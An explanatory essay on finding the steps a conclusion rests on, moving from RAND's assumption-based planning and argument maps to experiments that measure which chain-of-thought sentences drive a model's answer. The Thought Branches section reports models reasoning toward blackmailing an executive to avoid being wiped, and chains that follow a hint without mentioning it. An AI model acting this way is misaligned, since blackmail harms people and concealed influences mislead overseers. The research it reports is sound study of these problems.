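# Can AI models find and check the step on which their own conclusions depend?

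## What makes a step load-bearing?

An explanation supports its conclusion with a series of statements, or steps, and the conclusion seldom depends on all of them equally. A load-bearing step is one that would overturn the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. The weakest step, the one most likely to be wrong, may be a different one. AI systems now produce explanations too long for a person to read carefully, so researchers ask whether these systems can find the load-bearing steps in their own explanations, whether training makes them better at it, and whether checking one chosen step does more good than checking them all.

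The AI models in question are language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) and write by repeating that prediction. Many models write a chain of thought, a passage that works through the problem, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. The model typically writes that it needs all three sides, writes that the longest is missing, states the Pythagorean theorem, calculates 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. Each of those six statements is a step. Splitting a problem into steps often gives better answers than going straight to the result.

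In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored high more likely. The verifier is a model or program that judges whether an answer, or a single step, is correct. If it checks only final answers, an attempt with a false step but a correct answer scores as high as one with no errors.

### Assumption-Based Planning

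Military planners had a method for finding load-bearing steps long before language models existed. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when it had become risky to base a plan on a single most likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organization's operations or plans. An assumption is "important" if its negation would lead to significant changes in those plans. It is "vulnerable" if a plausible event would make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date planners consider. Without a horizon, every assumption would count as vulnerable, since almost anything can change given enough time.

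The RAND team admitted that this was an unusual sense of "important". One assumption behind the Army's plans was that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations. The Army had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing for that, but its operations would stay the same if it sometimes had to fight alone, so the assumption did not count as important. Another assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective. This one did count, because the whole concept might fail if they were not. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, the 2002 book that grew out of this work, Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing".

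The method has five steps. In the book's version, planners first list a plan's assumptions, then identify which are load-bearing and which are vulnerable. For assumptions that are both, they define signposts (events that would warn them an assumption is failing), shaping actions (things to do now to keep it from failing, or occasionally to make it fail) and hedging actions (things to do now in case it fails anyway). Dewar's running example is a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the other person will be available is always load-bearing, but it is far more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday. The weather forecast is a signpost. Having an unreliable car repaired is a shaping action, and asking a neighbor whether their car will be free that evening is a hedging action.

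In the Army study, the team read the planning documents, interviewed their writers, and agreed on 23 assumptions, of which 15 were stated in the documents and eight were not. The 1993 report prints nine as examples. Looking back, Dewar and colleagues thought that only the unstated ones among those nine were arguably important. Checking each sentence of an explanation may therefore miss the assumption on which its conclusion depends.

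For the method to work on reasoning as well as plans, "vulnerable" has to mean "likely to be wrong" when it describes a step in an argument. Future events can overturn a plan's assumptions, but a line of algebra is already right or wrong when someone writes it.

### One argument, taken apart

Suppose Anna has a job interview in the city and reasons as follows.

1. The interview starts at 10:00.
2. The 8:10 train reaches Central station at 9:20.
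3. The office is a fifteen-minute walk from Central station.
4. So she will reach the office at 9:35.
5. The café next door will be quiet then, and she can go over her notes there.
6. So the 8:10 train will get her to the interview on time.

The weakest step is the one about the café, which is a guess, but an error there is harmless because a crowded café would not make her late. The starting time is load-bearing, but Anna has the invitation in front of her, so there is little reason to doubt it. The step to look up is the train's arrival time, which is both load-bearing and doubtful. She remembers it from last year's timetable, and if the train now gets in at 9:50, the conclusion is false.

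Dewar and colleagues had a rule for cases where the list of assumptions grew too long. They ranked assumptions by risk, which they took to be roughly the product of an assumption's importance and its probability of failing. For a step in an argument this becomes

value of checking ≈ P(the step is wrong) × P(the conclusion falls, if the step is wrong)

provided that all checks cost the same and a check reliably finds the error. Some invented numbers show how it works. Give the café guess a 50% chance of being wrong; the second factor is zero, so the product is zero. Give the starting time a 1% chance of being wrong, and assume the worst if it is: the product is 0.01. If the timetable has a 20% chance of being out of date, and one change in four would be large enough to make Anna late, the product is 0.05, five times the value of rereading the invitation.

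The second factor is needed because a step can be slightly wrong or very wrong. Anna has 25 minutes to spare, so if the walk takes 20 minutes instead of 15, step 3 is false but the conclusion still holds. If the walk takes an hour, the conclusion is false too. Whether a step is load-bearing therefore depends partly on which error one is considering.

The first factor is harder to get right than the arithmetic makes it look. Dewar and colleagues advised planners against cutting the list early because, in their own field, the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe had once looked unlikely enough to strike off.

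So far the argument has been treated as words on a page. 

Once a person or program has produced a piece of reasoning, we can ask three separate questions about it: what the conclusion needs, what led to the answer, and where the reasoning went wrong.

Logical dependence is a property of the written argument alone, so a reader can work it out from the text. Without step 2, step 4 no longer follows, and without step 4, neither does step 6. Argument maps make these dependencies easier to trace by drawing lines from each statement to the statements it supports.

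Causal dependence concerns how the author reached the conclusion. Suppose a language model wrote the six steps in response to a question that mentioned Anna had already bought a ticket for the 8:10. That detail may have made the model likely to answer "on time" from the start. An experimenter can test whether the answer depends on step 2 by changing 9:20 to 10:20 in that step, letting the model continue, and checking whether the answer changes. If the model still concludes that Anna will be on time, its answer does not depend causally on step 2, although the written argument fails without it. Conversely, deleting the remark about the café might change the model's answer, even though nothing follows from that remark.

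To find an error, we have to compare the steps with the facts. Suppose the interview actually starts at 9:55 and the train actually arrives at 9:50, so Anna would walk in at 10:05. The first error is the earliest incorrect step, here the interview's starting time. Correcting only that leaves the conclusion unchanged, because 9:35 is still before 9:55. Correcting only the train's arrival time gives the right answer, that she will be late. The train's arrival time is therefore the decisive error, the one whose correction alone would have made the conclusion right. Step 4 is also false, but only because it relies on the wrong arrival time. A load-bearing step can also be correct, as all of them are in a sound argument.

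### Essential on paper, idle in the model

We might hope that a person's stated reasons are the ones that led to their conclusion, but we have less reason to hope this of a language model. When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, by predicting tokens. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* describes the result as a justification at the level of content, not a trace of the activity inside the model.

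That 2026 paper treats such a justification as a legitimate kind of explanation. That may well be right, but the justification does not show which steps the answer depended on.

The steps a model describes can differ from the ones it used to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, including a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The carry is load-bearing in the school method, since without it the sum comes out as 85 instead of 95, but the model got at least part of its answer another way. The model gave this description in reply to a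 question about its method, so the case is weaker evidence about chains of thought that a model writes while still working on a problem.

A step can be load-bearing in the written reasoning even when the model's answer doesn't depend on it. In one kind of case that Barez and colleagues describe, a model working on a triangle problem gives the longest side as 16 cm, then a few lines later uses the correct value of 13 without comment and gets the right perimeter. A reader who followed the text literally would have got 33. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites experiments with similar results, in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or put mistakes into it and the model's answer often stayed the same.

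Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, takes the evidence to show that chains of thought often justify an answer after the fact. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that some of what looks unfaithful may only be incomplete. A chain of thought compresses the model's computation, so it can leave out one influence, such as a hint in the question, while reporting others correctly. This seems right, and Barez and colleagues also accept that a chain need not mention every internal computation. But incompleteness explains only what is missing from the text, not why one can falsify a written step without affecting the answer. How common such idle steps are is an empirical question.

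### Why oversight depends on it

Oversight here means people checking what AI systems do and why, and much of it already relies on reading chains of thought. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and used a language model to classify them by what they claimed about it. In 217 of them, the main claims depended on the chain accurately describing a model's computation, and 31 of those relied on it for safety purposes such as human oversight or detecting deception. These counts are estimates, because the language model read only excerpts and its classifications are rough.

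Length is the harder problem. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American reported that the model first produced hundreds of pages of logic and calculation. Outsiders could not read those pages because OpenAI published only an abridged version of the chain of thought, which Smithsonian Magazine described as a rewritten summary.

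By October the amount of text per problem had grown. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems and estimated, very roughly, that each had taken 1 million to 20 million tokens. If most of that was reasoning text, and a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 to 1,000 hours to read the text for one problem, without stopping to check anything. Only ten of the results came with even a compressed summary of the model's attempts.

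Mathematics has a partial remedy in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. About 42% of the October results had a complete Lean proof. A computer can easily check every step of such a proof equally thoroughly, but it cannot check whether the proved statement is the one mathematicians intended. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched for the October results.

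The same gap came up in OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that 1,147 pages of material were still waiting behind the Lean version. In early November, the five physicists reviewing the proof reported that they were concentrating on whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal argument, rather than starting with a line-by-line reading (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues reported that these checks had found a problem with the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim.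 It was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

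## How do argument maps show what a conclusion rests on?

An argument map is a diagram of a piece of reasoning, usually with a box for each statement and arrows showing which statements support which. According to *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015), logic teachers drew such diagrams in the nineteenth century, but they caught on much later, once software had removed the tedium of drawing them by hand.

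A map of Anna's argument about the 8:10 train would have her conclusion, that she will be on time, at the top. The interview's starting time and her arrival at 9:35 would go below it, and the train time and the walk would go below the arrival. The remark about the café would sit to one side, with no arrow leading to the conclusion. Many mapping programs also let users add premises (supporting statements) that the author never wrote down, and draw them with a dashed border. Anna's map needs at least one of these, that the 8:10 is running that day.

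### Linked and convergent premises

Two premises for the same conclusion may depend on each other, or they may be separate reasons. In the standard example in the literature, a man at the poolside has a wet swimming suit and plastered-down hair, so he has been swimming. Most logicians call these premises convergent, because each is a reason in its own right. If we replace the premise about his hair with the general statement that a wet swimming suit implies its wearer has been swimming, the two premises are linked. Together they make one reason, and neither gives much support without the other. Mappers usually draw a shared arrow or bracket for linked premises and separate arrows for convergent ones. In a serial chain, the conclusion of one inference becomes a premise of the next, as Anna's 9:35 arrival does.

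The distinction between linked and convergent premises matters for finding the steps on which a conclusion depends. If a conclusion has only linked premises, one false premise can be enough to leave it unsupported. When one of several convergent premises is false, the others still give the conclusion some support.

To tell linked premises from convergent ones, textbooks recommend a deletion test, in which the analyst removes a premise and sees what happens to the support for the conclusion. In *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, Yu and Zenker (2022) set out five versions that the philosopher Douglas Walton had collected. In four of them, the analyst supposes either that the premise is false or only that its truth is unknown, and then asks either whether the conclusion has lost all its support or whether it has too little left. The remaining version compares how strong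 the premises are together with how strong each is alone, and counts them as linked if the difference is large.

These versions can give different answers for the same argument. Under an earlier version, from a textbook by Stephen Thomas, premises are linked if removing one weakens the support for the conclusion. By that standard the wet suit and the plastered hair are linked, because two signs of swimming are stronger evidence than one. The test would classify almost every convergent argument as linked.

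Yu and Zenker's main objection applies to all five. Analysts are supposed to work out an argument's structure first and use it to judge the argument's strength, but the deletion test already requires them to judge how well the remaining premises support the conclusion. Two analysts can therefore map the same text differently. With the wet suit removed, they must decide whether plastered hair is enough. One who remembers that taking a shower also plasters down hair will say no and draw the premises as linked, while one who is more easily persuaded will say yes and draw them as convergent.

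Yu and Zenker also point out an inconsistency. The poolside argument is convergent only if the wet suit is sufficient on its own, but the other argument is linked only if the same wet suit is insufficient without the general statement. Filling in the unstated premise beforehand doesn't help, because an analyst who may do that for one argument may do it for the other, and then the linked argument becomes convergent. They still think that dependence between premises matters and want a definition of it that doesn't rely on a required level of support, but they don't have one.

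Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, called the search for a test to separate linked from convergent support futile. He holds that the distinction applies primarily to how premises support a claim, and only secondarily to kinds of argument. Support is convergent if the premises divide into groups that each bear on the conclusion independently, and linked if they don't. When an author's words don't settle which kind of support is meant, an analyst can make a more or less reasonable decision, but there may be no correct answer.

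Under this definition, a linked argument does not always fail when one of its premises is false. Hitchcock gives an example that concludes there is no life on Mars from three premises: life would put Mars's atmosphere in an unstable equilibrium, the atmosphere is not in one, and Mars is an asteroid. The third premise is false, but the other two support the conclusion just as well without it. So a critic who refutes one linked premise still has to check whether the conclusion depends on it.

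Hitchcock advised evaluating the argument and forgetting the classification, since the test requires the evaluation anyway. That seems right here. Anyone looking for the steps a conclusion depends on wants to know whether the rest of the argument suffices, so it is not a flaw that the deletion test requires evaluating this. The answer is only as good as the judgment behind it. For a deductive argument, one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, logic can settle whether the conclusion still follows. In the example of the man at the poolside, how well the remaining premises support the conclusion is a matter of degree.

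Deleting a premise is also different from doubting it. Hitchcock gives the example of an argument that doctors should not deceive patients about their condition, which relies on a general rule about when deception is unjustified. A reader who doubts the rule should think the argument weak. The same reader might reasonably have found the argument moderately strong if the author had left the rule out.

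### Deleting steps one by one

Once someone has drawn a map and decided which premises belong together, a computer can use a short procedure to find what the conclusion rests on. It stores each inference as a set of premises and the statement that follows from them. Linked premises go in the same set, while convergent reasons go in separate sets that lead to the same statement. In Anna's argument, the two inferences that matter are from steps 2 and 3 (the train time and the walk) to step 4 (her arrival at 9:35), and from steps 1 and 4 (the starting time and her arrival) to step 6 (she will be on time).

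1. Begin with the statements that the argument takes as given.
2. Add every statement that follows from an inference whose premises are all present, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.
3. Delete one step, forbid the program to derive it again, and repeat the first two stages.
4. If the conclusion is now missing, mark the deleted step as load-bearing. Put the step back and try the next one.

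In Anna's case, the conclusion no longer follows if any of steps 1 to 4 is deleted, but it still follows without the statement about the café. The program also catches circular reasoning. It starts from the given statements and adds another only when those already included support it, so two statements that support only each other are never added.

Now suppose Anna adds a seventh step: a friend who works in the same office takes the 8:10 every day and is at her desk by 9:40. Together with the starting time, this is enough for the conclusion. The program now marks only the starting time as load-bearing. It no longer marks the train's arrival time, which was the step most worth looking up, because the conclusion now follows without it. But if the arrival time and the friend's routine are both wrong, the argument no longer supports the conclusion. Deleting one step at a time will always miss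 a pair like this. A program can also delete pairs and triples, but an argument of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to test.

Testing steps by deleting them one at a time takes little computation, even for thousands of steps. Drawing the map correctly is the hard part, whether a person or a language model does it. If the mapper misses an arrow, a step the conclusion depends on looks unnecessary, and if the mapper treats two linked premises as separate reasons, both look unnecessary.

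Deleting a step also doesn't distinguish a small error in it from a large one, and a conclusion that has lost its support may still be true. The RAND planners supposed that an assumption was false instead of removing it, which is closer to what "load-bearing" means.

### Why there is no critical path

Project managers use critical-path analysis to find the tasks on which a deadline depends. They list a project's tasks, how long each takes, and which tasks must finish before others can start. The chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest is the critical path, and it sets the earliest date on which the project can end. A day's delay on that path delays the whole project, while tasks elsewhere have some slack.

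Arguments and project schedules are both graphs in which later items depend on earlier ones, and Anna's 25 spare minutes are a fair counterpart to slack in a schedule. But doubts combine differently from durations, so looking for the critical path of an argument can mislead. If a project needs two pieces of work that can go on at the same time, one taking nine days and the other five, it will be ready after nine days, and speeding up the five-day job gains nothing. If a conclusion needs two premises, one with a 9% chance of being false and the other with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 14%, so removing the smaller doubt does help.

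The length of a chain of reasoning is also a poor guide to its reliability, since twenty lines of correct algebra are safer than one guess. A standard project network can't represent convergent reasons, because every task that leads into another has to finish first, whereas an argument with several sufficient reasons needs only one of them to hold.

### How doubt adds up

Probability theory gives a better account of how doubt travels through a map. In 1975 Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, defined a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. For any deductively valid argument,

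uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false too, so the chance that the conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this result to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

The limit is low for a few good premises, but it grows with every premise. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the statement "this ticket will lose" is 99% certain for each ticket. Together, the 100 statements imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Adams and Levine showed that when a conclusion needs all its premises, and the premises don't contradict each other, its uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, up to complete certainty that the conclusion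 is false. Even if errors occur independently, 100 premises that are each 99% certain have only about a 37% chance of all being true.

Real arguments often have some redundancy, and then the sum of the premises' uncertainties overstates how uncertain the conclusion can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an argument with four premises, p, q, r and s, whose conclusion is that p is true and so is at least one of q and r. The premises' uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11. Since s is irrelevant to the conclusion, it can be left out, which lowers the upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty to 5/11.

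Adams and Levine improved the limit further by looking at groups of premises. They called a group essential if the conclusion no longer follows once the whole group is removed, and minimal if no smaller group within it is essential. In this argument, p is a minimal essential group by itself, and q and r form another. A premise's weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal essential group that contains it, or 0 if it belongs to none. So p has a weight of 1, q and r have ½ each, and s has 0. Multiplying each premise's uncertainty by its weight and adding the results gives an upper limit of 3/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty.

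The encyclopedia calls this weight the "degree of essentialness", but leaves the word "minimal" out of its definition. The omission makes no difference with the four premises here, but it would if the conclusion were that p is true and so is at least one of q, r and t. The original definition would then give q a weight of 1/3. The encyclopedia's definition would give it 1/2, because p and q together are an essential group of two, though not a minimal one. The limit calculated with the encyclopedia's weights would still be valid, but looser.

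The deletion procedure marks any premise with weight 1 as load-bearing. The weights also let readers compare the unmarked premises.

### A conclusion with a reason to spare

Suppose someone concludes that a museum is open today. Their linked premises are that it opens on Tuesdays (uncertainty 0.10) and that today is Tuesday (0.05). A neighbor also reports that visitors went in this morning. If visitors did go in, that would be enough on its own to support the conclusion, but the neighbor is often mistaken, so "visitors went in" gets an uncertainty of 0.30.

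No single premise is essential, because the premise about visitors is enough to show that the museum is open, and so are the two premises about Tuesday together. The conclusion loses its support only if the visitor premise and at least one Tuesday premise are removed. Each premise therefore belongs to a minimal essential group of two and has a weight of ½. The uncertainties add up to 0.45, so the weighted limit is half that, 0.225.

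The exact worst case is lower again. Adams and Levine found it by linear programming, a method for making a quantity as large or as small as possible within fixed limits, but here it can be worked out by hand. The conclusion loses all its support only if at least one of the Tuesday premises is false, and the chance of that is at most 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The worst case is exactly 0.15, the combined uncertainty of the better reason, because the two Tuesday premises might never be false together and the neighbor might be wrong whenever either is false.

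Lowering the uncertainty about the opening hours from 0.10 to 0.09 reduces the worst case from 0.15 to 0.14. But the worst case stays at 0.15 if the uncertainty about the visitors, the weakest step, drops from 0.30 to 0.20. Adams and Levine noticed the general pattern that, roughly speaking, the conclusion's worst case is most sensitive to the premises that are already the most probable.

That holds for small improvements. A phone call to the museum's front desk that confirmed the visitors beyond doubt would settle the question and reduce the worst case to zero. If the call instead showed that the neighbor was wrong, one of the Tuesday premises would, in the worst case, be false half the time (0.15 out of 0.30). The rule of multiplying a step's chance of being wrong by the chance that the conclusion would then fail assumes a decisive check like this. Under that rule, the visitors are the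 better step to check, at 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the opening hours. The best step to check therefore depends on how conclusive the check will be.

Adams and Levine suggested that people who care mainly about the conclusion should put the most effort into the premises with the largest weights. They cautioned that the weights don't reflect how making one premise more certain may change the probability of others.

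All of this also depends on whether the reasons fail together. If the three premises about the museum are independent, the chance that the conclusion loses all support is (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) × 0.30, or about 0.044, less than a third of the worst case. But the neighbor may have read the same out-of-date leaflet about opening hours, then seen a queue in the street and assumed it was for the museum. In that case, the two reasons are closer to one reason counted twice, and the map would not show it.

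The gap can be much wider. In one of Adams and Levine's examples, the conclusion is that ten things are all the same thing, and the 45 premises are that each pair of them is the same thing. If each premise has an uncertainty of 0.1, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as 0.5. But it is at most 0.02 if the premises come from independent reports and all the possible patterns of identity were equally likely beforehand, even when each report is right only two times in three. Adams and Levine called inferences like this "deceptively deductive" because the logic is valid, but most of our confidence comes from an assumption about independence that isn't stated in the argument.

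These results cover only deductively valid arguments, which leaves out most everyday reasoning. For example, a wet swimming suit doesn't guarantee that its wearer has been swimming, because rain or a garden hose could have wet it. One can add the missing link as a premise, "a wet suit means its wearer has been swimming", and give that premise its own uncertainty. There is less agreement on how to combine separate inconclusive arguments. Hitchcock contrasts John Pollock, for whom a conclusion is only as well supported as its best argument makes it, with Marcin Selinger, whose formula gives two independent arguments of strength ¾ a combined strength of ⅞. Hitchcock thought the dispute came down to conflicting intuitions.

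### Does mapping make people better at analysis?

Researchers have mostly studied argument mapping as a way to teach critical thinking. They report results as effect sizes, which divide the gain in test scores by the spread of scores among students. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Van Gelder pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses and found an average gain of about 0.7, rising to 0.85 in the 15 studies where students did the most mapping. For comparison, he cited gains of 0.11 for an ordinary semester at college and 0.34 for all kinds of college courses in critical thinking.

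Those comparisons are less reliable than they look. The 26 studies tested students before and after a course, so van Gelder had to take his baselines from studies of other students. He also advocates the method, and his own group's results are included. He acknowledged that nobody had yet run a large randomized trial.

Studies without a control group reported somewhat larger gains in a 2015 meta-analysis of critical-thinking teaching in general, led by Philip Abrami. The average effect was 0.39 in studies with no comparison group, 0.33 in non-randomized comparisons and 0.30 in true experiments, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023). If the results of mapping studies were inflated to the same degree, a gain of 0.7 would shrink to a little over 0.5, still well above the average. Teaching that combined practical problems, discussion and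 mentoring also beat the average, with an effect of 0.57 (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023).

The choice of test may matter more. Many mapping studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, whose two forms are not equivalent and share some questions. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) note that other recent studies also gave students the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and found effects only a third as large as on the California test.

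Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen and colleagues taught a 12-week seminar at Princeton to 105 first-year students, in groups of fifteen. Each week the students mapped passages from philosophers such as Philippa Foot and David Lewis, spent about five and a half hours on problem sets, and revised their maps after detailed feedback. They answered an average of 2.6 more LSAT questions correctly at the end of the seminar than at the start, while a control group of 56 students who had not taken it gained about 0.5. The effect size was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04).

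In a separate comparison, a grader marked essays by 15 seminar students and 44 students from a lecture course on the same readings, without knowing who had written each essay. The seminar students did better by 0.87. Their essays had a clearer structure and showed a better grasp of the arguments.

This is the strongest evidence of the group, but the study was not a randomized trial. The university's usual admissions process decided who got into the seminar, though Cullen and colleagues tried to recruit controls who had wanted a place and missed out. The seminar students also began about 1.5 questions behind on the LSAT. That difference could have been chance, but it left them more room to improve. After the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the seminar students' advantage fell from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. The study is good evidence for an intensive course built around maps, but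 we can't tell how much the maps contributed, because the controls received no comparable training in analyzing arguments without diagrams.

Other findings point the same way but do not settle the question. *Improving First-Year Writing Using Argument Diagramming* (2015) found a significant benefit for student writing that remained after adjusting for other likely influences. A notice from Fairleigh Dickinson University describes a meta-analysis of 14 studies, published in May 2026, that found significant gains in critical thinking and academic writing, especially among students working in a second language. Students gained most when mapping came with focused, step-by-step teaching, and less when it ran through an entire course. This seems to conflict with van Gelder's finding that more mapping brings larger gains.

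The LSAT and the California test measure reasoning broadly, so a higher total does not show that students got better at finding the premise a conclusion depends on. Cullen and colleagues were already running laboratory experiments that test this skill more directly. In these experiments, beginners learn to analyze arguments from either diagrams or matching prose, then answer questions about the logical structure of new passages with the same kind of aid. If the diagrams themselves help, the group that has them should do better.

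## How can one measure which steps drive a model's answer?

An argument map shows which steps a written argument needs to reach its conclusion, but finding out which steps a model's answer depends on takes an experiment. The better experiments run the model repeatedly with and without a step and compare how often each answer comes up. Changing the step and running the model once is not enough, because a model usually picks each token partly at random, so its answer can change between runs even when the question stays the same.

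### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) made this comparison sentence by sentence in *Thought Anchors*. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to write long chains of thought. They picked ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they followed the procedure below.

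1. Cut the chain just before the sentence.
2. Let the model continue from the cut 100 times, each time to a final answer.
3. Keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. A separate program scores how similar two sentences are, and a score below the median for the whole dataset counts as different.
4. Put the original sentence back and let the model continue another 100 times. (These runs serve again as step 2 for the next sentence.)
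5. Compare the final answers from steps 3 and 4.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

importance of S = Σ p_without(a) × ln [ p_without(a) / p_with(a) ]

The sum runs over all final answers a, where p_with(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when sentence S stays, and p_without(a) is the share when something different replaces S.

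One of the ten problems was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. A tempting shortcut, multiplying five digits by four bits each, gives 20. Partway through its reasoning, the model dropped the shortcut and began converting the number to decimal. Suppose, with invented frequencies, that 75% of runs answer 19 when the sentence making this switch is kept, and the rest answer 20. Of 100 runs without that sentence, 60 start differently, and only 30% of those 60 answer 19. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.75) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.25), or about 0.45. Including the other 40 runs, which began with much the same sentence, would lower it to 0.17.

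In the real chain, the model's expected accuracy fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then jumped at the thirteenth, where the conversion began. The same pattern held more widely. Sentences that planned, or that expressed uncertainty and went back over earlier work, influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Yet calculations were the most common kind of sentence, at about a third of the total.

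An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, gives the opposite ranking. Under this method, calculations matter most and the thirteenth sentence seems to have no effect, because a model that has to answer immediately cannot carry out a plan it has just made. Resampling gives calculations low scores because the model will usually do them anyway once it has written the plan.

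This example separates causal from logical dependence. A proposal to convert a number to decimal is not a premise, so an argument map could leave it out and 19 would still follow from the decimal value, 419,430. The answer logically depends on that value, but the value may score low in the experiment.

Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary, and their sample of 20 chains from one model is small. The choice of problems also matters, because no sentence can have much effect on an answer that was never in doubt. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give some idea of how often that happens. They measure a step's advantage, which is the change it makes to the probability of the model's eventual answer. In the example above, the turning point raises the probability of 19 from 48% (counting all 100 runs) to 75%, an advantage of 0.27. Unlike the divergence,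 the advantage shows whether a step makes the answer more or less likely.

One study tested small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems, sampling 50 continuations from every step. On the hard AIME competition problems, nearly every response contained at least one step that shifted the probability of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Fewer responses did on easier problem sets. With the smallest model's thinking mode switched on, in which it writes a much longer chain of reasoning, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. This increase accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. Many of those responses may have no single step that drives the answer.

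### When the content comes back

A single resampling can also miss a step that matters. Suppose we cut Anna's argument before the remark that the office is a fifteen-minute walk from the station. The model writes something else there, mentions the walk three sentences later, and reaches the same conclusion. The remark scores close to zero even though the answer depends on the information in it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Thought Branches* by resampling repeatedly. After each cut, they search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If it is close enough, they cut again at that point and let the model continue. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds before its content stops reappearing. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears anywhere after the cut.

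The test used a fictional scenario in which an AI system that handles a company's email learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. It covered 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models. By the original measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. By the new one, sentences that planned the threat mattered more than statements such as "My primary goal is survival". Those statements disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003).

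This evidence is about sentences, and Macar and colleagues say it does not settle whether self-preservation plays a role inside the model. The stricter filter's results can also be hard to interpret, because if an idea nearly always comes back, the few runs without it are unusual and may have ended differently for other reasons.

Sometimes many sentences each have a small influence on the answer, and none stands out. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and collected 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted longer and longer openings of each chain after the same question without the hint. The longer the opening, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model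 stopped to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains.

### Decorative steps

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, used a quicker test. They change the numbers in a step by one, two or three, make the model answer immediately, and record how much its confidence in its original answer changes. They do this twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes in confidence.

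The second test detects steps whose influence is hidden because earlier steps can compensate for changes to them. For example, altering a step might lower the model's confidence from 99% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, but from 60% to 10% when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.26. The first test alone would give 0.02, which would suggest that the step had almost no effect.

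Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it looks useful but has very little effect on the answer. In their summary figures, they count steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In an older 7-billion-parameter model working on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

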